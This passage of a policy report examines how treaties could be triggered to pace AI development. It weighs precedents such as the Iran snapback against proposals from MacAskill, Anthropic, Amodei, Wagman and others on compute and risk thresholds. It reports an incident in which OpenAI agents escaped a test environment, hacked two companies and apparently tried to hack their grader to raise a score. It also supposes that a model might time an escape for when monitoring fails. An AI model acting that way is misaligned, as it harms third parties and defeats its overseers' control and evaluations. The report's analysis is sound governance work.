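Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, made the request in June 2021. It sponsored a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wanted to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific seabed. The two-year period ended on July 9, 2023 without a mining code. The Council declared that commercial mining should not go ahead without rules and set a new, non-binding target of 2025, but its July 2025 session also ended without a code. By then more than thirty states wanted a moratorium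 or a pause, and members still disagreed about royalties, environmental protection and inspection.

Members disputed the consequence of missing the deadline. Some read the text as obliging the Council to approve a plan, while others argued that an instruction to "consider" a plan must allow the Council to reject it. They never had to settle the matter, because no company had applied to mine commercially by the end of that session. In 2025 The Metals Company instead applied to the United States, which has not joined the convention, for permission to mine in international waters under a 1980 American law. China and many other states objected that only the Authority could grant such permission.

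Nauru's request forced the Council to spend far more time on the code. The threat of mining under incomplete rules gave reluctant members a reason to negotiate, but it also gave members who opposed mining a reason to question the deadline. They could do this safely because the Council would decide what to do with an application.

It would be risky for an AI treaty to leave the activated duties to be written later. Two rivals might agree that a declaration starts a year of negotiations on joint testing and limits on training. If the negotiations failed, the leading side's developers would have had another year to advance without limits. It would be safer to write crude duties into the original treaty, to apply from the declaration until the parties agreed on something better.

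### The return of sanctions on Iran

The parties to Iran's 2015 nuclear deal wrote out the full consequences of a breach before agreeing to it. Iran limited its nuclear program, and in return the UN Security Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed between 2006 and 2010. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore those sanctions without facing a Russian or Chinese veto.

Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the Iran nuclear deal, included a mechanism known as the snapback. Any state participating in the deal could notify the Council of an issue it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. Otherwise, the old sanctions returned. A permanent member could therefore bring sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, but could not use its veto to block their return. As in the oil-sharing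 system, the measures took effect by default.

The first attempt to use the Iran nuclear deal's snapback clause failed because of a dispute over who could invoke it. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to invoke the clause in August 2020, arguing that the Security Council resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members, including Britain and France, rejected this argument, and the Council's president took no action. The United States announced that the UN sanctions were back, but almost everyone ignored the announcement.

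Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, gave their own notice on August 28, 2025. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent. On September 19 a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later. The 30 days ran out, and on September 28 the three European governments and the UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as restored.

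Iran, Russia and China denied that the declaration had any legal effect. One of their two main arguments was procedural. The deal required a participant to take its complaint through a joint commission, and possibly to foreign ministers and an advisory board, before going to the Council. The three states said the Europeans had never properly completed these steps. The Europeans answered that they had started the dispute process in January 2020 and that Iran had not returned to compliance.

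The other argument was that a state which breaks an agreement cannot claim rights under it. The United States had left the deal and restored its own sanctions while Iran was still complying. The Europeans had failed to deliver the promised economic benefits, and in 2023 they kept sanctions they were due to lift under the deal. On this view the notice was void, so Resolution 2231 expired as planned on October 18, 2025, and the remaining restrictions ended too.

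The text supports the Europeans' position on one point, since it requires only that a participant "believes" there is a serious breach and assigns no one to check. It is harder to tell whether the Europeans still qualified to give notice, because the resolution refers to the deal but does not state that a participant loses the right by breaking it or skipping a step. No court has ruled on the question. In practice, two groups of states ended up following different law. The European Union restored its own sanctions within days, while Russia and China said they would not apply the UN measures. Their cooperation is among the most important, since China buys most of Iran's exported oil.

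### Who can act without the others

The two naval clauses released a party from limits. The snapback imposed limits on Iran and required every UN member to help enforce them, and the Moon Agreement promises rules that would impose limits. The two-year rule does some of both. A request obliges the Council to write rules, but if the Council misses the deadline, an applicant is meant to be able to mine without them.

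The need for cooperation explains much of the record. A government that invokes a release clause can act alone. Britain kept its destroyers and the United States designed larger battleships, and whether Japan accepted their reasons hardly mattered. A clause that imposes restraint needs the cooperation of the same states that may reject the declaration. Nauru's right was partly a release, but its company still needed a contract from the Council, so it got nothing from the missed deadline.

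Each failure needs a different fix. The Moon Agreement needs someone with the power to decide that mining is near. The seabed rule needed an interim code that took effect automatically. A clearer definition of its trigger would not have helped, because a state was willing to invoke the rule and the deadline was fixed. The snapback had a deadline, a full list of sanctions and parties willing to invoke it, but states disputed whether the notice was valid. A treaty could reduce that risk by stating which parties may give notice, whether a party in breach loses that right, and who rules on an objection within a few days. But better drafting would probably not have changed the minds of Russia and China, which had strong political reasons to oppose the sanctions.

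In the invented example, Sarda could invoke the agreement, but a panel decided whether Norland's developer had passed the trigger. If a declaration alone had been enough, Sarda could have stopped Norland's largest training runs on a suspicion, and Norland would have had strong reason to call the notice invalid. Like an early asteroid warning, a declaration is better suited to starting a modest step, such as an inspection or an urgent meeting.

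Norland and Sarda would also need an escalator clause. Suppose both limit training in 2029 and a third state outside the agreement appears to be catching up. Without a legal way to loosen the limits, one of them may withdraw. The 1936 version is the better precedent because it required a specific act by the outsider and gave the parties three months to agree on a new limit. In AI, three months could be too long for a government that feared losing its lead, and a party could abuse the clause if a rumor about the third state were enough to trigger it.

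## Which proposals would act when AI begins to automate AI research?

Proposals to act when AI begins to automate AI research are much less detailed than the oil and naval triggers, which governments negotiated word by word. None of the five discussed here includes treaty text. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) outlines a pact between rival states, which is the closest of the five to a conditional agreement. The philosopher Will MacAskill proposes that the United States commit in advance to a one-month pause, during which countries would draft treaties. Anthropic has described conditions under which it would expect to pause. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies have asked only for preparations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a three-step plan that ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.

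### A one-month pause to write the rules

MacAskill sketched his idea in a note for the research organization Forethought. He called it work in progress and did not plan to take it further. He thinks AI could speed up technological development, including the development of AI, by about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. He calls this period the intelligence explosion, and his proposal would take effect when it begins.

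A panel of leading experts would decide when the trigger has been reached. The panel would use technical benchmarks, AI investment figures and macroeconomic indicators as non-binding guides, so the trigger is broader than AI research automation. MacAskill wants the trigger to come late enough for politicians to see what is happening and for AI systems to help them think it through. He also wants it to come before one country is so far ahead that its rivals' threats no longer work. Those threats include stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), refusing to supply essential equipment and, at the extreme, nuclear retaliation.

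Once the panel had decided, the United States would pause frontier AI development for a month and host a convention. Delegates would draft treaties on further AI development and other matters that rapid progress would make urgent, such as new weapons of mass destruction, claims to resources in space, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing model weights. The United States would probably still have the final say. MacAskill compares this to the founding of the United Nations, when countries could join partly as a reward for opposing the Axis powers and the United States wrote almost all of the charter.

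He argues that the United States could safely pause for a month because its lead is probably longer than that, and that a joint pause would make rivals less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack. He also suggests that computer scientists could hold the government to its promise by forming a union whose members would refuse to do machine learning research after the threshold unless the United States followed the plan. The idea is inventive, but the union would be weakest when it was needed, because if AI systems could already do most of the research, they could also replace the strikers.

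A month is also very little time to reach an agreement. The International Seabed Authority could not finish a single mining code in two years. The pause would end after a month even if the delegates had agreed on nothing, so the United States, which would gain most from resuming, could let the time run out. MacAskill expects that people would do much of the drafting beforehand if they knew a convention was coming, and he notes that the delegates could extend it. But he does not specify who would have to agree to an extension, who would appoint the panel, or how anyone would check that the other countries had paused. Losing one month of a six-month lead to a false alarm would be unwelcome, but much easier to accept than a pause with no end date.

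### Anthropic's offer to pause if others do

In an essay of June 2026, Anthropic said it wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. News coverage described the essay as a call for a global pause, which is more than the company asked for. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to agree to stop "under the same conditions".

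Anthropic does not propose what those conditions should be or name a level of AI research automation at which everyone should stop. Its own condition concerns what other companies do, and the word "expect" leaves it free to decide otherwise. The company says it will research the verification systems and bring policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies together to discuss the open questions.

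Anthropic acknowledges that a coordinated pause would be difficult. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, they use general-purpose equipment, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology, but Anthropic points out that such arrangements took decades to build. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change which company was in front.

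Critics focused more on Anthropic's motives than on its conditions. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commercial motives. Besides the stock market filing just before the essay, the Fudan analysts point to the $65 billion Anthropic raised in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, and the two new models it released on June 9. They argue that a reputation for safety sets Anthropic apart from its competitors and supports its valuation, and that the figures it uses to warn of danger also show investors how advanced its technology is. They add that a pause would raise barriers to new entrants and prolong Anthropic's advantage.

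Others had similar suspicions. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market or to slow its competitors while it regrouped. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused the company of seeking "regulatory capture", rules that serve the company they are supposed to restrain. Nolan reports that Anthropic rejects that description.

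The timing is a reason to read the essay carefully, but it proves little about the proposal. A company about to sell shares has a motive to talk about safety, but a much weaker one to stop training the models that investors are paying for. Fudan's point about advantage is stronger because it holds even if Anthropic is sincere. If everyone stops at once, whoever is ahead keeps their lead, which gives Beijing a reason to object because Chinese developers are behind.

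The same analysts also doubt that a pause could reach the thousands of startups, university laboratories and open-source developers working on AI. That doubt is hard to reconcile with their claim that a pause would shut out newcomers. Anthropic's offer covers only developers at or near the frontier, so a small developer could keep working until it had almost caught up. A pause might fail to cover every developer that mattered, but it would do little to protect Anthropic from new competition.

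According to Fudan University, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, called the essay a "bait and switch" because its data mainly show software engineers working faster under human oversight, which is very different from AI improving itself. Anthropic had said that full recursive self-improvement had not happened and might never happen. Marcus's distinction matters more for a treaty than for the essay, since a treaty triggered by the volume of code could take effect while people still directed the research.

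### A request for tools

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had broken out of a sealed test environment, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

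A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatories. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

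The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the developers' statement does not call for a stop or a pause. The statement also contains no trigger, so it could not serve even as an outline for a conditional agreement. OpenAI came closest to supplying a trigger when it endorsed the request and said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, but it gave no figure.

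The signatures carry some weight because of who signed. The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and several Anthropic founders, and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company. The signatures are weaker evidence of what lab employees think overall. Andrew Trask calculated from LinkedIn staff numbers that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of July 28, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. A little under half of all the signatures came from Anthropic, which gives people who distrust its motives some reason to distrust the statement.

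The signatories differed on whether a slowdown is needed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for it. He also thought the United States and China would be enough to start with. Gao and Ball could both sign the statement because it leaves open when anyone should use the tools.

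Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, complained about this vagueness. A casual reader might take "emerging risks" to mean AI agents that break into other companies' computers, while some signatories might mean the end of humanity. Soares also doubted that security measures and oversight would help once AI systems were improving themselves. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks this was the right choice, since a blunter text would have had fewer signatures.

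That makes sense for an open letter, but it postpones the disagreement. Engineers cannot build a system for monitoring AI research automation until someone decides what it should measure and how accurate it must be. A tool that detects very large training runs, for example, would be little help if the parties later chose a trigger based on how much research AI systems do without supervision.

### Amodei's global step

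In September 2026 Amodei proposed a three-step plan for pacing AI development. By pacing he means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so, not that anyone should halt training. In the first step, each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to immediately. In the second, companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. In the third, the United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

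He used to think a slowdown made little sense. In 2023, when public figures first called for a pause, models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. The acceleration of AI research and the OpenAI incident changed his mind. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take control of computers across the whole internet.

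The global step is the only part of the plan that would need an agreement between rivals. Amodei's summary gives it no trigger or duties, and only warns that the problem of verifying compliance should be taken seriously. In November, Amodei (2026) described it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also welcomed the new US-China hotline for AI incidents. Shultz (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Amodei went a little further in a television interview, saying the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI in making biological weapons. That ban would cover one use of AI and apply immediately, regardless of how much AI research had been automated.

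Amodei also argues that if China doesn't slow down, democracies should give up no more than their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead and could use AI to dominate democracies militarily. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. But the Council on Foreign Relations estimates the American lead at six months to a year, so his plan can gain that much time only if export controls lengthen the lead considerably or China slows down as well.

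Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, makes a similar criticism. He writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead is much shorter than that, he concludes that an international deal is probably necessary and faults Amodei for saying so little about it. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

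In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Five months earlier, Anthropic had written that having the option of a temporary pause would be good for the world. One can oppose pausing now and still want to be able to pause later. But a Chinese negotiator might reasonably ask which circumstances would change Amodei's mind, and a trigger would specify them.

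Critics also disputed Amodei's account of China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but questions what it means to "lead", since one country might have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories and more AI in everyday use. He also warns that a large American lead could convince Chinese leaders that they were running out of time to act, and that they might attack or sabotage American projects. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and that a company founder should not be making diplomatic recommendations. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If he is right, it will be hard to persuade China to accept Amodei's combination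 of safety talks and continued export controls.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, considers who should decide. It recommends a United Nations process on verification and a body to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This body should have wider legitimacy than any one coalition. China might accept it more readily than one that democracies had designed without China. This approach would probably be slower, as the long effort to write rules for the Moon suggests.

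### Should a company set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a more basic objection to the September plan. He likes all three steps in the abstract and believes Amodei is sincere, but he thinks the details of each step benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise the steps if they got in its way. He points out that Amodei is worried about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's listing. In Karpf's view, Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing Anthropic already does, which lets the industry design its own regulation.

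Karpf's main example is the outside evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors and backs them with large fines. Without such backing, Karpf expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. Evaluators on ordinary salaries would work beside much better-paid Anthropic staff and would eventually apply for their jobs.

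Part of this criticism is too strong. Amodei had already called on governments to require other companies to admit evaluators. In November he proposed legislation that would require such access and testing by government agencies or organizations they license, and would let the government block a model's release or training. These are the public powers Karpf found missing, although Congress would still have to enact them. The proposals also include a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor.

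Amodei's other defense is Anthropic's record. He describes a "race to the top" in which a careful company attracts talented people and its competitors then copy its practices, and he writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In November, Anthropic delayed its next large training run by six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company. But he argues that its race to build superintelligence induces others to race, and that its safety standards are still woefully inadequate.

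Karpf's objection is weaker against the global step than against the other two, because governments would be the parties to a treaty and a company could not revise it when it became inconvenient. Companies would still have influence because they hold most of the evidence about AI research automation and would help their governments define it. A developer that expected to reach the trigger first could lobby for a definition that its own work did not meet.

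### Wagman's rule for when to brake

Wagman published her proposal days after Amodei's September essay. She used to chair Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and also led the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering. She has no AI company to promote. She had thought it fair to ask whether leading AI companies had competitive reasons for wanting the race to slow. The OpenAI incident and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned about self-improving AI made her take the companies' concern more seriously.

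She starts from the assumption that the United States and China will not trust each other, and will not soon agree about surveillance, censorship or military AI. They need to agree only that neither of them gains from losing control of an AI system, or from one that enables a catastrophic biological or cyber attack. Wagman therefore advises them not to negotiate a permanent speed limit. They should negotiate when to brake, using warning signs such as these:

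- rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems do autonomously;
- more sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate the tests that evaluate them;
- fast progress toward dangerous abilities in biology or hacking;
- unusual jumps in computing use, which suggest that a developer is scaling up aggressively;
- development practices that leave people much less able to see what increasingly autonomous systems are doing.

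If the agreed signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified steps before reaching it. The proposal does not depend on perfect verification. The aim would be to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that each side did better by complying.

This proposal has the main parts of a conditional agreement: parties, a trigger and dormant duties that would bind both sides. AI research automation is only the first sign on its list. The other signs are useful because a developer that hid how much of its research was automated might still be detected through its use of computing, but they also give the parties more to disagree about.

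In the OpenAI incident, the agents broke out of their test environment to improve their score and, according to Amodei, tried to hack the software that graded them. That would probably count as a sophisticated attempt to manipulate an evaluation. But Wagman's rule also requires the parties to find that danger is outpacing safeguards, and they would argue about that. China could cite Amodei's forecast for the next 6 to 12 months. The United States could reply that only one company's containment had failed and that OpenAI had already paused training in response. Sweden faced the same kind of dispute over its oil shortage in 1979.

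Wagman's rule does not specify who would settle that dispute, the levels for the warning signs, or the steps that developers would have to slow. Two governments could accept her approach in principle within a few meetings and then spend years negotiating those three points.

The table compares the five proposals by the terms a conditional agreement would need.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Duties | Parties | Left open |
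|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's convention (advance commitment by one state) | Start of an intelligence explosion | Expert panel | One-month pause while delegates draft treaties | United States, plus states that also pause | Threshold levels, choice of panel, terms of any extension |
| Anthropic's offer (conditional offer by a company) | Other frontier developers verifiably stop | Not stated | Slow down or pause | Frontier developers in several countries | Milestone, ending rule, adjudicator |
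| "Pacing the Frontier" (request for preparation) | None | Not stated | Support work on tools for pacing | Addressed to the US government | When to use the tools |
| Amodei's global step (policy plan) | None in his summary | Not stated in his summary | Coordinate on AI safety | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Form and terms of any agreement |
| Wagman's pact (treaty outline) | Warning signs show danger outpacing safeguards | Not named in the rule | Slow or pause specified development steps | States, above all the United States and China | Levels for the signs, list of steps |

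## Which proposals use computing power or assessed risk as the trigger?

Wagman's warning signs and MacAskill's benchmarks don't specify the levels that would trigger an agreement. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers designed agreements with other triggers, such as a failed safety test, the amount of computing used to train a model, or an official finding that a model is too dangerous. These agreements were meant to address AI risk in general, not AI research automation. Training compute is an obvious candidate for a treaty threshold because several laws already use it, but figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 suggest that a compute threshold could miss research automation altogether.

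### Pausing after a failed test

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme for AI companies rather than states. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people, finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and pauses work on similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
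3. Other developers hear of the result, either directly, through a public announcement or from a third party, and pause their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume the paused work only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

Step 3 makes this more than a company safety policy, because one company's failed test also stops its competitors. It could discourage testing, though, since a company that looks hard for dangerous capabilities risks having to halt its own best model. Alaga and Schuett expect some developers to skip the tests, so they suggest a whistleblower program, or an outside body with the right to read documents and interview staff.

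The scheme has four versions. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily, and only public pressure holds them to it. In the next, they agree with one another to pause under stated conditions. In a stricter version, a single auditor tests every developer's models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. States could remove that obstacle by writing the pause into a treaty and their own laws.

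What counts as failing is still undefined. Alaga and Schuett wanted a very high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that a dangerous model would pass. They called setting this threshold one of the hardest parts of the scheme and proposed no figure. They also left open which models count as "similar", which a competitor told to stop work would immediately contest.

### A ceiling on training compute

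A numerical trigger is easier to specify for computing power. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) used to train it. Suppose a data center has 100,000 AI chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29 days. Anyone who knows the number of chips, their working speed and the running time can estimate training compute without seeing the model.

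*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft by Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023), sets two limits. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ operations, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as security rules, risk assessments and outside audits. Above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ operations, states would prohibit all military and civilian development. The data center in the example would pass the Danger Threshold in 25 seconds and the Moratorium Threshold in about seven hours.

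Most of this draft is a ban, like the immediate halt that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes. A developer that passes 10²⁴ operations breaks the treaty instead of activating it. An international agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that the agency itself could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence.

The draft would require each state to prepare and regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a training run before or just after it crossed the ceiling, and for cutting off access to a dangerous model. This requirement would suit a conditional agreement well, because a government that had never rehearsed a halt might struggle to carry one out the day after a determination.

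Miotti and Wasil expected dangerous systems to need less computing power over time, so their draft would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. A less obvious problem is that the draft's definitions count only operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a developer could argue that most of its operations do not count. The dispute over Brazilian poultry depended on a similar kind of definition.

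### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed existing proposals and found training limits ranging from 10²¹ operations, proposed by Miotti and Wasil, to 10²⁵, proposed by the campaign group PauseAI. The treaty they propose themselves, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, gives no figure and leaves the limit to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States and several other countries.

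Under this treaty, cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers use. Once a model passed the threshold, audits would begin of the model, the developer's security and the developer's governance. The institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could do the other two audits. The governance audit would cover how the developer manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to ensure that development paused.

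Passing the compute threshold therefore triggers only inspection, and a pause requires a finding about the particular model. This is better than a fixed ceiling if many large models turn out to be harmless. It could also cover AI research automation, because Scholefield and colleagues quote a list of dangerous capabilities that includes AI development. But the treaty doesn't oblige the institutes to treat automation as an unacceptable risk, and two institutes could disagree.

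The institutes might also be unable to check each other's work. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get the deepest access only to models from its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. In the invented example, Norland's institute would decide whether Norland's leading developer had to stop, and Sarda would have to accept that decision without being able to check it. The seven-member panel was meant to avoid this dependence on one country's institute.

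A further difficulty is that the network of safety institutes had left China out. In a 2025 article for the South China Morning Post, Barten urged Presidents Trump and Xi to sign a conditional treaty and bring China into the network. He wanted both countries to enforce the treaty by controlling computing power on equal terms, which would replace the United States' unilateral hardware controls. At the time, China had no official national safety institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organizations that together did similar work.

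### Could anyone estimate a risk of 0.002 percent?

In an earlier version, Barten, who works at the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed that the parties halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. A developer could continue if it showed a regulator that its model's risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, or one chance in 50,000.

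He took the figure from nuclear safety, as the level of risk that society accepts for reactors. The 2025 paper cites a looser American goal of keeping a reactor's annual chance of core damage below one in 10,000. Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk for a whole plant because they know how often pumps, valves and backup generators fail, and can combine those rates.

Experience alone could not establish such a low figure for AI. To be 95 percent confident that the risk was below one in 50,000 a year, a regulator would need about 150,000 years of operation without an accident, added up across many copies of a model. Developers replace their models within months, and a new model may behave differently.

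The alternative is to break the risk into parts, as reactor engineers do. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of trying to escape control in a given year, monitoring has a 1 percent chance of missing the attempt, and people then have a 20 percent chance of failing to stop it. Multiplying these gives a 0.002 percent yearly risk of escape. However, the calculation assumes that the attempt and the monitoring failure are unrelated. Unlike a reactor pump, a capable model might wait until it expected the monitoring to fail, which could make the real risk up to a hundred times higher.

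Nobody has measured the three inputs precisely enough, either. Current risk judgements combine tests, internal monitoring and expert opinion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions about it. A foreign regulator without METR's access could not tell 0.002 percent from 0.2 percent, and METR probably could not either.

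The effect of a risk threshold would depend on who had to prove that a model met it, so two states could agree to the same number and expect opposite results. Barten put the burden on the developer, so if no one can demonstrate a risk below 0.002 percent, the rule would indefinitely halt any model it covers. If the regulator had to prove that the risk was higher, nearly every model would pass.

The limit applies to each model separately, so a hundred models that each just met it would together carry a risk of about 0.2 percent a year. The 2025 treaty drops the numerical limit and refers to "unacceptable" risk, though it would let institutes ask developers to show that risks stay below quantified levels. That wording better reflects what anyone can measure, but it gives the institutes much more discretion.

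### What the December 2026 figures mean for a compute trigger

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than this, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities. He attributed this to progress in algorithms, which he thinks has dominated the growth in capabilities over recent years. He also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run, even if nothing restricted the speed of its research.

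Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that reliance on the 10²⁶-FLOP threshold had left the hacking of Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also expects capabilities to improve faster as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

This is a serious problem for a treaty about AI research automation, because automation would itself make the threshold obsolete. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 10²⁵ in 2028, or about 10²⁴ if automated research doubled the pace of improvement. At that doubled pace, a limit set at an annual meeting could be nine times too high by the next one.

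Training compute is also a weak indicator of what a model does after training. The Claude agents that worked on supervising stronger models used about $18,000 of computing, a trivial sum for a large developer. A company could automate far more of its research by running additional copies of a model it already had, and a trigger based on training compute would not detect this because there would be no new training run.

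OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November 2026. Developers would agree not to go below a given pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text before its later training, until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior. But a limit on loss can block a less capable model while allowing a more capable one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks after pretraining. Developers could also game the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that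 never used the letter "Z". Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit.

### Using compute to choose whom to inspect

Compute still has a practical advantage over any test of capability because outsiders can count it. It runs on physical chips from a few suppliers, and large data centers need a lot of electricity. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capability is becoming harder to measure. Even when evaluators get inside a company, they may be unable to share what they learn. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment, saying it could help other developers. Such redactions are meant to keep evidence from readers like rival governments.

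The December figures may also be less damaging than they look. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called them "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that the new methods of 2026 cut the computing needed to about a third. If so, a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would still take 10²⁶, which is a great deal of computing to hide. His figures are guesses, but he is right that the disclosure doesn't show that anyone can build the most dangerous models with little computing.

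A compute threshold is therefore best used as what Scholefield and colleagues call an "initial filter". The parties would use it to choose whom to inspect, then use evidence about automation to decide whether heavier duties applied. As with the asteroid warnings, a false alarm would be tolerable because the first response is mild, so the parties could set the threshold low and revise it often. Some researchers recommend revising it every couple of months.

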